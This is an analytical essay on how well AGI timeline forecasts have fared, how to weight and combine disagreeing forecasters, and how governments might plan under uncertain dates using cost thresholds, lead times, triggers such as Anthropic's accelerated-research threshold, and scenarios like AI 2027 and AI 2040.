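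Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem nobody could predict the solution date of, though they took its age as a hint that it would probably not be solved soon. That was reasonable in 2012, and it shows that forecasts of when an insight will come can be too late as well as too early.

The miss is weaker evidence for early AGI than it first appears. In 2023 researchers expected the Millennium problem to take slightly longer than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so they expected a machine that solved it to be able to do nearly everything else already. Instead, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that it failed all of Epoch AI's tests of ordinary staff work. The researchers were wrong about the order as well as the date. Their late dates for work that a computer can check now deserve much less trust, but their dates for other work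 may still be about right.

### Forecasts that came too early

The claim that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred is too broad. Epoch AI scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected AGI early.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
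| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench score and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. They also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges did, which is respectable, but for revenue only 58% did.

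OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% in a single step while the survey was open. Forecasts made before that were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. Epoch AI's own analyst expected the score to clearly exceed 50% and was wrong. Forecasters who moved their AGI dates a long way after METR's November assessment also risk reading too much into one jump.

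Longer-range forecasts have also given dates that were too early. In 2023 the Metaculus median for the first "weakly general" AI was January 2026, but no such system has arrived. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four open or too early to grade.

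### AI 2027 at 70 to 90% of its own pace

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace it predicted. If the scenario predicted that a measure would rise by ten points in a period and it rose by seven, progress on that measure ran at 70% of the predicted pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. A July update raised this to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90%.

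The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on some measures and slower progress on others. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, and it predicted that a leading company would reach a $500 billion valuation four months earlier than OpenAI did. But OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly higher than forecast. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, according to Todd's figures, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

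The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the measures. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, while the median of the individual predictions gave 84%. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At 84% of that pace, the date becomes July 2028, and at 58% it becomes about the end of 2029. For the August grade, the group also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, as out of date.

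Even a fair grade covers only the early part of the scenario, which mostly extends existing trends and has done that well. The grade is little evidence of whether the disputed part will happen, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and progress explodes. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the dates for slower growth in compute and staff as well as for the pace of progress so far. In February, this moved the explosive period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

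### Whether a good record carries over to AGI

We can't tell from the benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey whether people with early or late AGI dates are right. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but Epoch AI found that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). Some sceptics expect fast progress on benchmarks but think benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI, and resolving more benchmark questions will not settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

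Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to show how well calibrated any forecaster is. Skill at forecasting other subjects is only a partial substitute. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI systems now forecast as well as the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how much worse they do on unusual ones. The same doubt applies to human superforecasters, whose forecasts of AI progress were among the slowest despite their skill at geopolitics.

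Scoring forecasts before their target dates also favours people who expected fast progress. If AI reaches some level in 2026, a forecast of 2030 for that level is already known to be too late, but nobody can show that a 2030 forecast is too early until 2030 has passed. Todd's table has the same bias, because by October AI could already have passed a forecast for the end of 2026, while a forecast that looked too high might still come true.

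Scorers also choose what to count, and many are scoring their own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Either figure is defensible. State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48%. Whether that is good depends on how likely the predicted events were, which can't be judged because the forecasts lack probabilities.

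Some forecasts are easy to score but nearly irrelevant to when human-level AI will arrive. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one by the journalist Kevin Roose, who thought an AI company would probably claim in 2026 or 2027 that it had built AGI. Greg Brockman made such a claim in September, so Roose was right, but the claim doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived.

### Turning a record into a weight

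Suppose that two sources forecast the same milestone under the same conditions. One gives it a 10% chance by the end of 2032 and the other 75%. These figures are illustrative. A reader who trusts the cautious source three times as much as the bold one gets

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 75% = 26%

With the weights reversed, she gets 59%. The choice of weights alone more than doubles the answer.

She also has to choose whether to average the probabilities or the logarithms of their odds (10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 75% is 3 to 1). Averaging probabilities suits someone who thinks one of the sources is right but does not know which. Averaging the logarithms gives more influence to probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

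| Weight on cautious source : bold source | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 26% | 20% |
| 1 : 1 | 43% | 37% |
| 1 : 3 | 59% | 57% |

The weights matter more here than the method, so the reader needs a principled way to set them. One way is to multiply each source's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose she starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the cautious source, and AI then solves a famous mathematical problem. If the cautious source had given that a 10% chance and the bold one 50%, the weights become 3 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.5, or 3 to 5, and her estimate for 2032 rises from 26% to 51%.

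That is a large change to make because of one theorem, and it assumes that being right about mathematics is as informative as being right about AGI. If she thinks it is half as informative, she can use the square root of the ratio between the two forecasts, about 2.2 instead of 5, and her estimate rises to 38%. If she thinks it is not informative about AGI at all, her estimate stays at 26%. Todd's record is also a reason for restraint. He beat most forecasters on benchmarks but gave the mathematical breakthrough a slightly lower chance than the median LEAP expert did. He and the LEAP experts answered differently worded questions, but a reader who judged forecasters by that one result would give him less weight.

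Weighting by record works well when there are many resolved questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus' contest between people and AI forecasters, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a statistical tie, while adding the weaker bots to make a team of all 274 widened the gap to 12.08 points. For AGI, nobody has a record that could identify the ten best forecasters, which is a reason to distrust any weighting that nearly eliminates one side's view.

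### Forecasts that cannot be averaged

The calculation above is meaningless if the two sources forecast different events. The midpoint between the Metaculus median of 2030 and LEAP's 2050, for example, is 2040, but that is not a forecast of either milestone.

Forecasts of different milestones can still constrain each other. If one milestone includes everything in another, the first cannot be more likely than the second to arrive by a given date. A reader can also link two milestones by estimating the step between them, such as the one from SAR to TED-AI. Because that estimate is her own judgement, she has to defend it openly instead of hiding it in an average.

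Conditions need the same treatment. Suppose the bold source's 75% forecast applies only if there is no deliberate slowdown. If the reader thinks there is an 80% chance of no slowdown, and sees no chance of the milestone otherwise, her figure for that source falls to 60%. Giving the bold source three times the weight of the other then yields 48% instead of 59%.

Much of the gap between forecasters may remain even when they all forecast the same milestone under the same conditions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

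### Counting forecasters who read one another

Giving every source equal weight can count the same evidence more than once. If three sources give 75% and one gives 10%, their average is 59%. But if the three rely on the same evidence, as the company leaders largely do, counting them as one source lowers the average to 43%. Equal weighting can also pull the average down to 26%, if three surveys of people who have not looked at recent evidence give 10% and one other source gives 75%.

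Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project, and METR's Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. Todd, who scored LEAP's forecasters, is one of them.

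Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models of compute as independent methods, and say that the shift towards earlier dates in all three strengthens the evidence for those dates. It does so only a little, because all three have shifted in response to the same new AI systems.

It is better to group forecasters by the evidence they rely on and weight the groups. One group extends METR's time horizons, another starts from Anthropic's reported speed-up, and a third reasons from how slowly past technologies spread. Some people belong in more than one group. If METR's redacted evidence turned out to have an innocent explanation, all the forecasts that depend on it would move later together, however many there were.

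## Deciding what to plan when the date is uncertain

A dated transition plan schedules measures for specific years on the assumption that AGI will arrive by a set date. A government that expects AGI by 2030 might plan to open retraining centres in 2028, change its liability law in 2029 and replace part of its income tax in 2031. A security agency might require AI companies to be able to protect their models from foreign spies by a certain year.

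A plan built around an arrival date needs a single year, but the forecasts do not agree on one. Their medians range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they refer to different milestones. The dates also change faster than most governments can pass laws. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. By November, when Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, revised their forecasts, the date had moved roughly three years earlier, so a ministry that had built the January forecast into its annual budget would have been relying on an outdated date.

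People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks it already has, so a law that takes effect "when AGI exists" could lead to lawsuits over whether it applies. Different measures also need different dates. Employers may take years to adopt an AI that can do a job, so help for displaced workers could come too early if it is timed to the arrival of AGI. Protection against AI-assisted attacks may need to be in place before then, because attackers can use a dangerous ability as soon as it exists.

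### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can affect when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review of forecasting methods for RAND, point out that early dates attract money and talented people, which can speed up development. Early dates can also alarm regulators, who may slow it down. They compare this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, and Gordon Moore came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

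The AI Futures Project's forecasts could just as easily be self-defeating. In August 2026 the group clarified that its forecasts describe what will happen "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". Three months later it used its new dates to argue for a pause. If companies and governments follow that advice, progress will be slower than is technically feasible and the dates will no longer apply. Critics would probably then call the forecasts wrong, although nobody could test them.

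This condition makes the forecasts suitable for only some decisions. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if nobody did, so it should use a forecast that assumes full speed. Suppose that forecast gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and the government thinks its slowdown would cut this to 30%. If it goes ahead with the slowdown, it should use the 30% to work out how many retraining places to fund, because budgeting for arrival at full speed would contradict the rest of its plan.

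Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a given investment or treaty would change the date. A minister who is told only that there is a 20% chance of AGI by some year can't tell whether anything the ministry does would change that chance.

### Why planners need dates anyway

Parliaments vote budgets for particular years, and a trainee nurse or electrician needs to know when the course ends. Some measures also take so long that they have to start before the need is obvious. Sarma and colleagues give the examples of unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers can carry between jobs, all of which need years of legislative and administrative work. If a government waits for mass layoffs before starting, the first people to lose their jobs will have no protection.

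Waiting for forecasters to agree is not a solution either, because they may go on disagreeing until AGI arrives. A government that waits is also relying on a forecast, since waiting makes sense only if AGI is far enough away.

Planners can, however, set dates for the things they control. Legislators can decide when a law takes effect, when its funding ends and when parliament must review it, without predicting when AGI will arrive. Reviews need to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. While they were writing in late 2025, four leading AI companies released major models within 25 days.

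### When acting early is worth the cost

A simple rule can replace the single date. Suppose that a measure costs C if the government takes it now, and that being unprepared when AGI arrives would cause a loss of L. Acting now costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L if AGI arrives within the period and nothing if it does not, so with a probability p of arrival it costs pL on average. Acting now is cheaper when

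p > C / L

The costs and losses here are invented. A measure that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 is worth taking if the chance of AGI is above 10%. One that costs 4 and prevents the same loss needs a chance above 40%. Giving the same two forecasters opposite weights produced illustrative chances of 26% and 59% for arrival by the end of 2032. The cheaper measure is worth taking at either figure, so two ministers who disagree about AGI can still agree to fund it. The more expensive one is worth taking only at 59%, so the argument over forecasters' records matters for that decision.

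Real measures rarely prevent the whole loss, and many are useful even if AGI never comes. If e is the share of the loss that the measure prevents, and B is what the measure is worth regardless of AGI, the rule becomes

p > (C − B) / (e × L)

If the measure costing 4 prevents only half the loss, it is worth taking only if the chance of AGI is above 80%. If it prevents all of the loss and would be worth 3 even without AGI, that threshold falls to 10%. When B is as large as C, the measure is worth taking whatever the chance of AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are valuable whenever AGI arrives, such as expert staff in government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with strategies that make sense only for certain dates, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach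 to the workforce if it is not.

The rule is easy to abuse, because a large enough loss justifies almost any measure. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 10, a measure costing 4 is justified at a probability of 0.04%. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to arguments that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. They add that the harms of acting early are easy to overlook because they are spread out and gradual. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone noticing its absence.

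There are two partial remedies. The planner should count those hidden costs in C, even if she has to guess them. She should also rank measures by the expected loss each prevents per unit of cost, since they all compete for the same money. An enormous L then raises the value of every measure that addresses it by the same factor, so the ranking among those measures depends on how well each would work.

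### Lead time and warning time

The rule so far treats the choice as now or never, but most measures can also start later. A measure can safely wait for a warning sign if the warning time is longer than the lead time. The warning time is how long people have between a sign that they accept and the harm, and the lead time is how long the measure takes to work once someone has decided on it. Otherwise, the measure has to start before the sign appears.

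| Measure | Lead time | Warning time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments under an existing law | 3 months | 12 months | 9 months after the sign |
| A government team that tests new models | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months before the sign |
| Retraining system and portable benefits | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years before the sign |

Planners will often have more warning for measures to help workers than for security measures, because slow adoption gives them time to see job losses coming. That would not be true if AI automated many office jobs at once. Sarma and colleagues warn that retraining might also be useless in that case, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

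Lead time also changes which part of a forecast matters. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. A measure that takes two years will be ready in January 2029 if it starts in January 2027, and a year later if it starts in January 2028. The delay makes a difference only if AGI arrives in 2029, because the start date doesn't affect whether the measure is ready in any other year. If AGI arriving before the measure is ready causes a loss of 10, the delay adds 10% of 10, or 1, to the expected loss. If the downside of starting a year early is smaller than that, the measure should start in 2027.

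The same forecaster gives a 27% chance of arrival in 2027 or 2028. Measures that take two years to prepare would then come too late, and only quick ones could help, such as tighter security at AI companies or an agreement among them to slow down. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they describe would not be ready under the earliest credible dates, and they advise starting immediately on what people can do quickly. They also call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 one of "limited operational consequence", but it determines whether anything that takes two or three years to build will be ready in time.

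### Plans tied to triggers

A trigger-based plan ties action to an observable event instead of a year. The government decides in advance what it will do if, for example, unemployment among office workers passes a certain level. It then changes spending and rules based on AI's observed effects, whichever forecaster turns out to be right.

Triggers work best when part of a measure can start without them. Suppose the measure costing 4 can be split. The government spends 1 now on drafting the law and hiring a core staff, and the other 3 only if the trigger goes off. If AGI arrives and the trigger has gone off in time, the late start still causes a loss of 2. If the trigger doesn't go off in time, the government suffers the full loss of 10 on top of the 1 already spent.

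| Plan | Average cost if AGI has a 26% chance | Average cost if AGI has a 59% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole measure now | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Nothing until AGI arrives | 2.60 | 5.90 |
| Two stages, trigger always works | 2.30 | 3.95 |
| Two stages, trigger fails one time in four | 2.63 | 4.69 |

With a perfect trigger, the two-stage plan costs the least at both probabilities, so people who disagree about the date could agree on the plan. If the trigger fails one time in four, doing nothing costs slightly less at 26%, and taking the whole measure now costs less at 59%. The table also makes triggers look better than they are, because it leaves out false alarms.

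Sarma and colleagues suggest different triggers for different fields. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before its release, while help for workers can respond to job losses and wages, provided the systems for delivering it are already in place. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. They suggest that planners should stop assuming a late date if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or largely automates more than half of AI research.

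The first example needs to specify a success rate, or two officials could read the same chart and disagree about whether to act. If the tasks that AI completes half the time were about a working week long in September 2026, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass two weeks around the start of 2027. If the trigger requires 99% reliability, it might not be met until the end of the decade.

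Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic "trip wires" work. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single event like this changed policy much. They prefer to use such signs to structure regular reviews, without committing anyone to a response. This avoids mistakes from a badly chosen threshold, but it removes the main benefit of a trip wire, which is that nobody can postpone the decision once the event has happened.

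### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic has tried a trigger of this kind, and its experience shows that one can go wrong in many ways. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if its safeguards were not ready by the time its models reached the next level of ability. A rewrite in February 2026 moved away from hard commitments. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

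One of its thresholds is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra says has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate that it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research, rather than extra compute or some other input. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers found it unclear, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous edition.

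Measuring the speed-up was harder than defining it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in the February edition did not support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

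By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so the results could no longer rule much out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk "low" but with less conviction. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

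Anthropic's public position then changed within days. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company had not judged any current model to have met it and was still considering policy changes to keep humans in control. On 5 November METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic said that its Mythos 5.2 model had not met the threshold. A day later it declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is based on the models Anthropic expects to build and on its overall pace.

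If the July models did cross the threshold, the company took almost four months to announce it. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that AI can complete roughly doubles in that period. The company needn't have acted in bad faith, because METR's estimate of the speed-up was too uncertain for anyone to identify the week in which the true value passed 2. If the speed-up rises by 1 over a year and the measurement is uncertain by 0.5 either way, the date of crossing is uncertain by six months either way.

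Outsiders were in a worse position than the company. Anthropic decided for itself whether it had crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. In August, a government that had tied its own measures to this threshold would have been relying on a public statement that was less worrying than the private one.

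The threshold sensibly counts expected progress as well as observed progress, which gives earlier warning. But this makes the trigger depend on a forecast, and using triggers was supposed to avoid that.

A better trigger would be set well below the level that matters. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate in late September was a speed-up of at least 1.5, so a trigger at that level would have gone off about six weeks before the announcement. It would also have raised more false alarms, which is acceptable if the first response requires few resources. The plan can also treat a saturated test as a crossed threshold until someone produces a harder one, so that losing a way to measure progress leads to caution instead of delay. The plan should specify the response before the trigger goes off, because eight days before the announcement Anthropic was still considering its response.

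### Scenarios and published plans

Scenario planning starts from several possible futures instead of one date. A planner might take AGI in 2028, AGI in 2035 and no AGI before 2045, then ask how each proposed measure would turn out in each. The planner goes ahead with the measures that do tolerably well in all three and delays the rest until there is evidence about which future is coming. Military planners already work this way. They prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

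The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began building its scenarios for advanced AI with a systematic first stage, and its staff then wrote drafts. Independent experts criticised the drafts in structured sessions, and the team compared notes with other projects, including *AI 2027*. Outside critics can catch a future that the team left out because it seemed uncomfortable or dull.

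Planning with scenarios still requires probabilities. A ministry that divides its money equally among three futures has in effect treated them as equally important. It also has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and people who disagree about AGI will disagree about that too.

Some published proposals try to keep options open instead of choosing a date. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, argued that the world should preserve the ability to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In the decision rule, preserving that ability is a measure with a small C that makes a much larger measure possible later. The option is worth having only if a pause could begin quickly. Each side would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and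 building one has its own lead time.

The most detailed published plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, was released in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It describes how the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 2040 date is a result the plan is meant to bring about, not a prediction it relies on. The group calls the plan a recommendation, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its reasoning that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with negotiated limits on AI and robots, and citizens receive a share through a dividend.

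One reader of the announcement raised the obvious political objection that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that makes an agreement with China necessary. The reader also thought the plan left out a likely alternative, in which the American government simply takes over the AI companies. Kokotajlo discussed how the two countries might reach an agreement, and what might happen instead, in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

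The plan's other weakness is its timing. In July the group assumed that, without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. By November it thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, before the political change that the reader had identified. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. A pause needs a handful of companies to agree, so it could start sooner than a treaty, but each company would have to believe that its rivals had stopped too.
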